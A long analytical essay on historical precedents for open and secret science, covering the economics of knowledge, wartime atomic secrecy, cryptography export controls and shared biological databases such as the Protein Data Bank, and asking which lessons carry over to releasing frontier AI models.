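# Historical precedents for open scientific collaboration and whether they transfer to frontier AI development

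## What researchers share, and how to test whether a lesson carries over to AI

In open collaboration, people share their results, data, code or materials so that others outside their group can use and build on them. Most academic science works this way at least in part, since researchers publish papers and, in many fields, also deposit the data behind them. Programmers do it when they publish source code under a licence that lets anyone change it. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) use the term for both direct work towards a common goal and looser collaboration, in which one group reuses what another has released.

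The best-known successes of open collaboration include the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, and the operating system Linux. Scientists and governments have also withheld research on atomic physics and dangerous pathogens. Drawing on these histories, some people want AI developers to publish their most capable models much as programmers publish code, while others want those models handled more like weapons research. Whether either analogy holds depends on why sharing or secrecy worked in the earlier case.

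### Why knowledge is cheap to share and hard to sell

Economists class knowledge as a public good because one person's use of it does not use it up, and its owner cannot easily use it while keeping it from others. The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, illustrates the first property with Thomas Jefferson's image of a man who lights his candle from another man's without leaving him with less light. On the second, he notes that knowing something can be done is a large step towards finding out how.

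In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that because copying information costs almost nothing, society gains most when everyone who can use a discovery gets it free, but a price of zero pays nobody to make discoveries. If a seller does charge, the first buyer can copy the information and resell it for less. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists high heat. To have a complete property right, the discoverer would have to be able to charge everyone who later relied on that fact, as well as every researcher who took the hint and tested related metals.

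Suppose research costs C and would give n users benefits worth v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. The research is worth doing if v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ exceeds C, but a firm will do it only if the part of that sum it can collect exceeds C. Arrow showed that a gap between the total benefit and what the inventor collects remains even when the inventor can charge any royalty. If an invention cuts the cost of making one unit of a product from c to c′, no producer will pay a royalty above c − c′ per unit, because it can still use the old method. For a small improvement, the inventor charges exactly c − c′, the product's price stays the same, and the inventor captures the whole gain. For a large improvement, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall below c, which gives consumers a benefit the inventor cannot collect. The incentive is therefore weakest, relative to the benefit, for the biggest inventions. An established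 monopolist has even less reason to invent, since part of any new profit only replaces profit it was already making.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. He concluded that governments or other bodies not run for profit would have to pay for it.

Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in 1959, and he revised parts of it in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006). He had assumed that nobody could patent a natural phenomenon, but patent holders had since obtained rights over isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also come to think that "market failure" was a thin explanation of universities, because showing that markets do a job badly does not explain why some other institution does it well. He stood by his claim that patents on basic findings slow progress, because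 nobody can tell in advance which line of work will succeed, and a patent holder can decide who gets to try. Unlike Arrow's argument, this one would apply even if research had all the money it needed.

### Credit as payment

Scientists who give their findings away still need a reason to produce them. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that recognition gives them one. One of the scientific norms he described was "communism", meaning common ownership of findings. Under this norm, scientists have no right to control their discoveries and can claim only esteem for making them, which depends on publishing. Secrecy violates the norm, and Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished and whom later writers admired for his talent but considered selfish. Scientists hold one another to these norms, though Merton did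 not claim that everyone meets them.

David explains why credit has to go to whoever comes first. A mine owner will pay about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper reporting the same result is worth far less than the original. Universities therefore pay a basic salary, often tied to teaching, and add promotion, prizes and research money for those who make a discovery first. Researchers can't prove they were first without telling others what they found, so competing for credit also leads them to share their findings.

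Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much coming first is worth in structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals there require authors to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps the entry hidden until about the time of publication. Using the archive's dates, they identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had finished the same structure without knowing of each other. The losing papers drew 21 percent fewer citations, a real penalty but far from winner-take-all. Scientists expected a much larger penalty, with those in a survey of 822 guessing 59 percent.

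Fear of being scooped probably matters more than actually being scooped. Eighty percent of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. Credit for priority thus encourages researchers to disclose their findings at publication but also to keep much of their work secret until then. It also encourages them to rush. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that the structures with the most scientific promise attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and did them less well. They estimate that improving the poor ones has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

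A commercial company that depends on selling its knowledge has to control that knowledge. David regards open and proprietary research as two systems that depend on each other but reward opposite behaviour. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes largely from commercial research. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters to train such models.

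### What an AI developer can share

A biologist may share a finding, the data behind it, the code used to analyse the data, or a physical sample such as a cell line. AI developers can also share a model's weights or access to a running copy. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released nearly every layer. The findings layer is the report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods. Readers can learn from it which techniques worked and try them elsewhere, but with the report alone they would have to trust the results.

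Anyone can search Olmo 3's main training mix, which holds about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), to check whether a test's questions were already in the material the model learned from. Many researchers had studied reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for its answers, on models whose makers kept their training data private. In some of those experiments, meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues warn that leaked test questions can produce this effect. Without the training data, outside researchers could not rule that out.

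Training code lets outsiders repeat the process or change a step in it, if they can run the code. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that code that depends on a company's private software libraries is largely useless to anyone else. The Olmo developers also published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training, which let researchers study how a model changes during training, while the final weights alone show only the end state. *Represented but misread* (2026) used checkpoints from Olmo and from Apertus, another model family with public training data, to follow step by step how the later stages of training change a model's use of what it has learned.

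Sharing the final weights gives recipients the most practical power. They can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a new purpose and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or cut anyone off. If people can only use a running copy, the host keeps that control. Visitors to Olmo's public demonstration, for example, type questions and get answers, while the host pays for the machines and can filter, limit or end the service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open.

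Computer chips are a rough counterpart to physical materials, and no release includes them. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to about 2.75 million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour. That figure leaves out research ideas that might have lengthened the schedule. Running a large model is expensive too. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, needs at least eight H100s, or about 200,000 dollars for the chips alone. The weights are therefore a public good in the economists' sense, but the chips are not, because an hour that one person uses on a chip is unavailable to anyone else. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that copying a dataset takes nothing from it, but hosting, documenting and correcting it uses up somebody's labour.

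An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code. Open-source AI is released with weights, code and enough information about its training data for others to study, modify and share it. According to Linåker and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative's formal definition accepts either the data themselves or a sufficiently detailed account of them, and requires open licences throughout. Some developers market models as "open source" even though their licences are restrictive. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters for any comparison with Linux, because programmers can read and alter Linux's source code, whereas weights are closer to the finished program.

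Olmo 3 is not frontier AI. Its developers compare it with other open models of at most 70 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a similarly complete release of checkpoints, data mixtures and training code, describes a 16-billion-parameter model. Experience with models like these is good evidence of what openness lets researchers do, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the developer of a far more capable system were equally open.

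### Six conditions for comparing cases

The classical case for free distribution rests on the assumption that each additional user is a gain. This assumption fails for dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Some users will harm other people, so some of the terms in the sum v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ are negative, and cheap copying is no longer enough reason to give everyone a copy.

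A useful comparison between a historical case and AI therefore has to cover the harm as well as the incentives. The list below is this report's own working list, not an established standard.

1. The work divides into pieces that many people can supply. It helps if the pieces vary in size and if joining them together costs little, two points that Garrido-Merchán takes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler.
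2. Someone pays for the costly parts. Volunteers may supply the rest.
3. Contributors gain by sharing, whether in credit, in income or in better tools for their own work.
4. Others can check the quality of what contributors supply. Merton put the rarity of fraud in science down to this scrutiny and saw no evidence that scientists are unusually honest.
5. Sharing helps users and defenders more than it helps attackers. Writers on AI later built an offence–defence framework around this question.
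6. Someone can repair or recall a bad release.

Testing a lesson means asking which of these conditions made sharing work in the original case and whether they hold for AI. If data flowed freely because a public funder paid the full cost and required release as a term of the grant, there is no reason to expect the same from a company that has to repay its investors from sales. If a community dealt with flaws by distributing fixes, its experience offers little reassurance about weights already on thousands of private disks. The answer can also differ between parts of the same project. A laboratory might lose nothing by publishing a method for finding faults in its model, while publishing the weights would fail the fifth and sixth conditions.

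### Why famous successes are a biased sample

Famous open projects such as Linux are weak evidence that sharing leads to success, because hardly anyone remembers the programs that were published and ignored. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects share their work and 100 do not, and that 1 percent of each group becomes famous. Nine of the ten famous projects will have shared their work, even though sharing made no difference. On Hugging Face, the main site for publishing AI models, 1 percent of the models account for 99 percent of downloads, according to earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues. People who draw lessons from the open models they have heard of are therefore relying on that 1 percent.

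Hill and Stein faced the same difficulty, because scientists who lose a race often abandon the project, and abandoned projects don't appear in publication records. The Protein Data Bank also holds unpublished structures, so they could count those too. They found that 85 percent of the projects that lost a race were still published, while the scientists they surveyed had guessed 67 percent.

Secrecy also distorts the historical record. Historians can study leaks, but a tally of known episodes will miss both the attacks that never happened because nobody had published the recipe and the discoveries that nobody made because the data stayed secret.

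Failed projects and restricted research belong in the sample for this reason. Natural experiments deserve extra weight, because an event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some cases and not for comparable others. The protein races come close to this, since Hill and Stein found the winner very hard to predict from the standing of the teams. Most of the famous precedents offer no such comparison. With six conditions and only a handful of cases, it is easy to find a combination that fits every outcome after the fact. A condition therefore deserves more trust if it changed partway through a case and the results changed with it.

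## Atomic physics and cryptography, 1939 to 2000: two attempts to keep research secret

Physicists in the United States began to withhold results on nuclear fission in 1940, and Congress made this voluntary practice law in 1946. From the late 1970s, American officials also tried to restrain research on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, but they had largely given up by 2000. Both fields are dual-use. A reactor that generates electricity can also make material for bombs, and a cipher that protects a bank's payments can also hide a spy's messages. Atomic secrecy may have slowed some rivals, though historians disagree about how much. The cryptographers who published prevailed, which probably made most users safer.

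### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard urged him to keep the research secret.

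In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris, that he might soon send a cable about withholding publications. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

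The proposal finally reached them at the end of March, in a telegram from Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would delay printing but record who had priority. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

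Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, but his group also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that every rival would keep silent, and if they came second they might lose the money to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and American press reports suggested that the main facts were already leaking. Henry Smyth's official American history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart's account, which draws on the French group's own recollections, is more convincing.

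On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took a chain reaction seriously. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the general idea of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939, so Szilard could have hidden only the measurements that made the idea look practical.

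### Self-censorship in 1940

Szilard continued his push for secrecy by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, a paper titled "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon" (title from the editor's form, Tate 1940), and asked the editor not to print it yet. Its calculations showed a strong possibility that a reactor would work. Szilard also suggested that the government's uranium committee pay extra to young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had not yet made their names, but the committee did nothing. At its April meeting, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

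In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not noticed its connection with fission.

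Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Their protests strengthened the position of Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had begun to organise a review system that spring. Journal editors sent him doubtful papers, and he mailed them to a small committee that advised which ones to withhold. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. According to the Smyth Report, the system remained voluntary and had complete cooperation.

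Breit had an easier task than Szilard because he needed only American editors to agree, and nearly all the important American physics papers passed through one office. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but German troops were now pursuing a defeated French army.

Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British bomb project, recounts this in his 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. He is unsure whether the letter alone would have mattered, since Soviet agents had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

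### Did a missing number mislead Germany?

The best-known withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

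In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurements of graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water from then on and never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's value for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account after going back to the German reports. Physicists express absorption as a cross-section, an area that represents the chance that a nucleus captures a passing neutron. Both sides measured L, a distance that shows how far neutrons spread through graphite before capture, and then calculated the absorption cross-section:

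σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. Both sides took σₛ to be about 4 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), but the right value is about 4.9, so they overstated absorption by roughly a fifth. Park and colleagues recalculated the results, given here in thousandths of a barn.

| Material | Wartime value | Corrected value |
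|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Germany, 1941) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGS/AGX graphite (US, 1942) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite (US, 1942) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite (US, 1942) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could not work if its carbon had an absorption value above 7.8. Even the corrected value for Siemens graphite is only just below that. The graphite absorbed so many neutrons because it contained boron, which ruins the material at a few parts per million. Bothe ruled boron out because a colleague's tests had found none. Three months later Wilhelm Hanle found about seven boron atoms per million. But the German army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. German secrecy may have helped preserve the mistake.

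Germany would still have lacked clean graphite if it had corrected the error. The Americans found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to take over the largest manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. By February 1942, the German army had recognised in a review that the tested graphite contained boron, but it still judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

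This is strong evidence that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor by 1942, but it doesn't show what an earlier hint might have changed. If Fermi's number had been published in 1940, German physicists would have had a reason to look for purer carbon nearly two years before the army's decision, though they might still not have found enough for a reactor. Withholding the number also left an ally uninformed. Weart notes that the British, following refugee French physicists, still considered carbon an unlikely choice. Secrecy was probably a minor cause of the German failure, and the shortage of material was a larger one.

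### Restricted data and the Soviet bomb

The United States government published the Smyth Report in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report outlined the atomic bomb project but hardly mentioned plutonium chemistry. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, it was also meant to show the project's scientists what they could safely say. A group of physicists in Pennsylvania used the report as a starting point and worked out some of what it omitted. Soviet scientists also used it to help choose among possible methods.

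The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone works it out, even a private citizen using public sources. The Act also cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1979 the government used the born-secret rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally decided whether the rule is constitutional.

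Also in 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed its decisions. Stalin suspected a scheme to make the American monopoly permanent. Peierls thinks Stalin would have rejected the plan even if it had allowed vetoes.

By then Soviet agents had got past most of the secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Openly published research had also helped the Soviets. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) describes a 1940 paper in which Peierls showed how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to estimate that a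 bomb would need about 10 kilograms. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published it.

Yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949, four years after Fuchs's description. Stalin made the project a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and his officials did not then know where they would get the uranium. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved about a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

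The test still came earlier than many Americans had expected. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton predicted a Soviet bomb was at least four years away and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the test. According to Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the world learned of it three weeks later from President Truman, after American detectors had picked up the explosion.

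### Public research on ciphers

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key first, for example by courier. In "New Directions in Cryptography", Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people could agree on a key over a line that anyone might tap.

The two people choose a prime number p and another number g, both public. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder left when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by p. Both get the same remainder, that of gᵃᵇ, which becomes their key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 and has to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is easy with numbers this small,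 but nobody has published a practical method for ordinary computers when p is a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published the paper. He warned that presenting such work at international meetings could break American arms export law, which classed cipher equipment as munitions. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, but he wrote as a private member, and the agency denied prompting him. Hellman presented his students' results himself at a conference that October so that they would not bear the legal risk.

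The NSA then tried negotiation. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors could ignore its requests. The arrangement resembled Breit's system, but without a world war few academics had a strong reason to give up credit. Businesses also increasingly wanted good ciphers, and public research continued to grow.

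Codebreakers at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis proposed the basic idea in 1970, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found working methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997. Outsiders made the same discoveries within a few years, so the three men lost the credit and the secrecy only briefly kept the idea from others.

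### Why a published cipher can stay secure

A cipher has a method, which every user shares, and a key, which only the sender and receiver know. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A method built into thousands of machines will eventually leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas users can change a key in a moment.

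Publishing the method also lets experts attack it before anyone depends on it. The American standards agency NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard this way. It invited designs in 1997, accepted fifteen for public scrutiny and picked a Belgian one in 2000. The standard's shortest key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but years of failed attacks are better evidence of security than a designer's assurance. If a researcher finds a flaw in a product, they can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and the public later, so that the maker has time to repair it.

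The export rules nevertheless stayed in force into the 1990s. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, the government told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeal panel also ruled for him in 1999, though only on source code, the form that programmers read and write. The appeal court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent.

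Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export most encryption products of any strength after a technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. By then the old rules were already failing. Supporters of the email program PGP had printed its source code in books, which the rules exempted, and volunteers in Europe had scanned the pages back into computers. The old controls also did lasting damage, because web software kept supporting the weak ciphers they had required for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use them.

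### Scarce materials and copyable knowledge

The outcomes may have differed because a bomb needs scarce material and factories, while a cipher needs only knowledge. This fits the Soviet project well, since the Soviet Union had a description of the weapon in 1945 but still had to find uranium, and uranium oxide discovered in Germany saved it a year. It also fits cryptography, where customs officers could stop a cipher machine at the border, but controls worked much less well once ciphers ran as software on ordinary computers.

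The hydrogen bomb is a partial exception. Holloway reports that Fuchs passed on early American ideas for it, but those ideas did not work. Soviet designers pursued them until early 1954, when they found for themselves the principle that the Americans had found in 1951. A state with reactors, uranium and spies therefore lacked the idea for about three years. Ellis's discovery at GCHQ stayed ahead of public research for six years. These few cases suggest that keeping an idea secret gives a lead of a few years when capable people elsewhere are working on the same problem.

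Scarcity also doesn't explain why publishing ciphers did so much good. Users gained protection that outsiders had tested, though this somewhat hindered the agencies and police forces that wanted to read messages. Publishing a bomb design gives cities no comparable protection. The two fields differed both in their need for materials and in whether publication favoured defenders, and we cannot tell from two cases which difference mattered more.

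AI partly resembles both atomic physics and cryptography. Governments can try to control the scarce chips used for training much as they control uranium, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen weights can be given to everyone, and running a large model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Model weights also differ from a published cipher because they have no separate key. A cipher's users can keep their keys secret after the method becomes public, but whoever holds a model's weights has its capability. Training methods are closer to cryptography, because a good idea fits in a paper and a rival laboratory may think of it independently. The value of keeping such a method secret depends on how likely others are to learn it even if nobody publishes it.

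Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They expect American free-speech law to protect research papers and algorithms but probably not model weights. To censor a paper before publication, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also suggest that nuclear classification may have helped limit the spread of the bomb. That is hard to establish, because governments also restricted uranium and enrichment equipment during the same period. Mark and Scher also cite an official history that repeats the older graphite story, which Park and colleagues have weakened.

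*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind, so developers should not postpone safety research in the hope of a long secret lead. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Boudreaux and colleagues inferred from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept rules that lock in one country's advantage.

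Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors would struggle to monitor software. Governments also don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspection if it focuses on chips. But Hatz also reports that the comparison between chips and uranium is limited, because chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and because releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

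Hatz concludes that nuclear history offers useful concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even where its institutions would be poor models for AI. Her selection of 43 works favours a positive verdict, because she included only those that both engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. This excludes researchers who examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend.

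## Shared databases since 1971: protein structures, gene sequences and virus genomes

Biologists who built shared databases had the opposite problem from Szilard. Few people thought the data were dangerous, but many researchers were slow to share them. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the archive behind Hill and Stein's studies, grew partly because journals refused papers whose authors had not deposited their data. GenBank, an archive of gene sequences, came to rely on the same rule. GISAID, which holds virus genomes, attracts contributors by giving them some say over how others use their data.

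### How deposit became compulsory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Crystallographers determine this shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein and using the way they scatter to model the coordinates of each atom. In the 1960s they stored the coordinates on punched cards or magnetic tape and shared them by post. At a symposium in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to run a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. According to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*, he flew to Cambridge immediately afterwards to recruit Olga Kennard, who headed a similar archive for small molecules. The new archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), opened that October with seven structures.

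Deposit was voluntary. A structure could take years to solve, and a group that kept the coordinates could keep writing papers about them without competition. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) recounts that Hamilton's successor, Tom Koetzle, wrote to crystallographers about the archive and encouraged them to contribute. In the 1980s some of the archive's supporters lost patience. Richard Dickerson lobbied colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition urging researchers to deposit their coordinates, which almost 200 scientists signed.

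The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989 after several years of discussion. Authors were to deposit their coordinates, but they could ask the archive to delay release and did not have to supply the X-ray measurements. This compromise let a group keep some of its lead. Journals gradually adopted the rule, and nearly all that publish such structures now enforce it. Many research funders also require deposit, according to *Protein Data Bank*. The rule is easy to enforce because an editor only has to ask for the entry's code, and authors can't easily ignore it when their careers depend on publishing.

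It is harder to say how much of the archive's growth came from the rule. Scientists deposited 9,250 structures in 2011, more than in the PDB's first 25 years combined, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*. But methods had improved by then, and large projects had begun solving structures in bulk. Electron microscopy provides a more useful comparison. Since 2012, scientists have been able to deposit their raw images in a separate archive, but journals have generally not required it. Berman and colleagues report that only about 4 percent of the entries in the matching archive of finished maps had raw images attached. The lack of a rule may not be the only reason, because image files are very large.

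### Checking entries and keeping the archive usable

At first, PDB staff mainly checked that files had the right format and no obvious errors. Later they also checked whether the chemistry was plausible. They could not routinely test a model against the X-ray measurements until 2008, when depositing the measurements became compulsory. Around the same time, scientists suspected that some structures in the archive were fraudulent. The PDB convened a group of experts, who ran possible checks on all of the roughly 70,000 entries.

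One of the checks they recommended is called R-free:

R-free = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

F_obs is the measured strength of a scattered X-ray beam, and F_calc is the strength the model predicts. The sums cover only the beams, usually 5 to 10 percent of the total, that the crystallographer set aside before fitting the model. Adding false detail to the model can always improve its fit to the other beams, but it won't improve the fit to those set aside. A lower value is better, and a good model typically scores around 0.2.

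The PDB now produces a report for each entry that ranks it against the rest of the archive. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013) recall in *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* that the archive asked the main journals in 2010 to require these reports with manuscripts, so that reviewers would see them. Hill and Stein used measures of this kind to judge the structures in their study of scientific races.

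Somebody also has to keep old files readable. The original PDB format copied the 80 columns of a punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file, so depositors had to split very large structures into several files. A replacement existed by the 1990s, but users resisted it because hundreds of programs read the old format. The main software developers agreed to switch only in 2011, and the archive made the new format compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019. Paid annotators do much of the daily work. Burkhardt, Schneider and Ory, who were annotators themselves, remark in *A Biocurator Perspective* (2006) that even structural biologists don't understand the job well.

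The Protein Data Bank passed 200,000 structures in 2023. Users downloaded files from it 900 million times in 2019. Centres in the United States, Europe and Japan run it jointly. The American centre depends on grants from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. Anyone can use the data for free and for any purpose.

### AlphaFold's debt to the archive

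Even before the PDB opened, researchers hoped that a collection of known structures would help them predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Such predictions are hard to judge if the structure is already public, because a method's designers may have adjusted the method, knowingly or not, to fit it. To avoid this, the organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, ask experimenters for proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Contestants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental structures.

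The main score lays the prediction over the experimental structure and counts how many amino acids fall close to their correct positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If 70 percent fall within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, 98 percent within 4 and 100 percent within 8, the score is 89.5. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered its predictions comparable with experimental results for many proteins.

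DeepMind had trained the model on about 170,000 structures from the PDB, and the model also used public databases of protein sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so comparing related sequences from many species gives clues about which parts lie close together. No company could have cheaply recreated five decades of experiments. CASP could provide convincing evidence that the method worked only because experimenters kept a few structures secret for some months.

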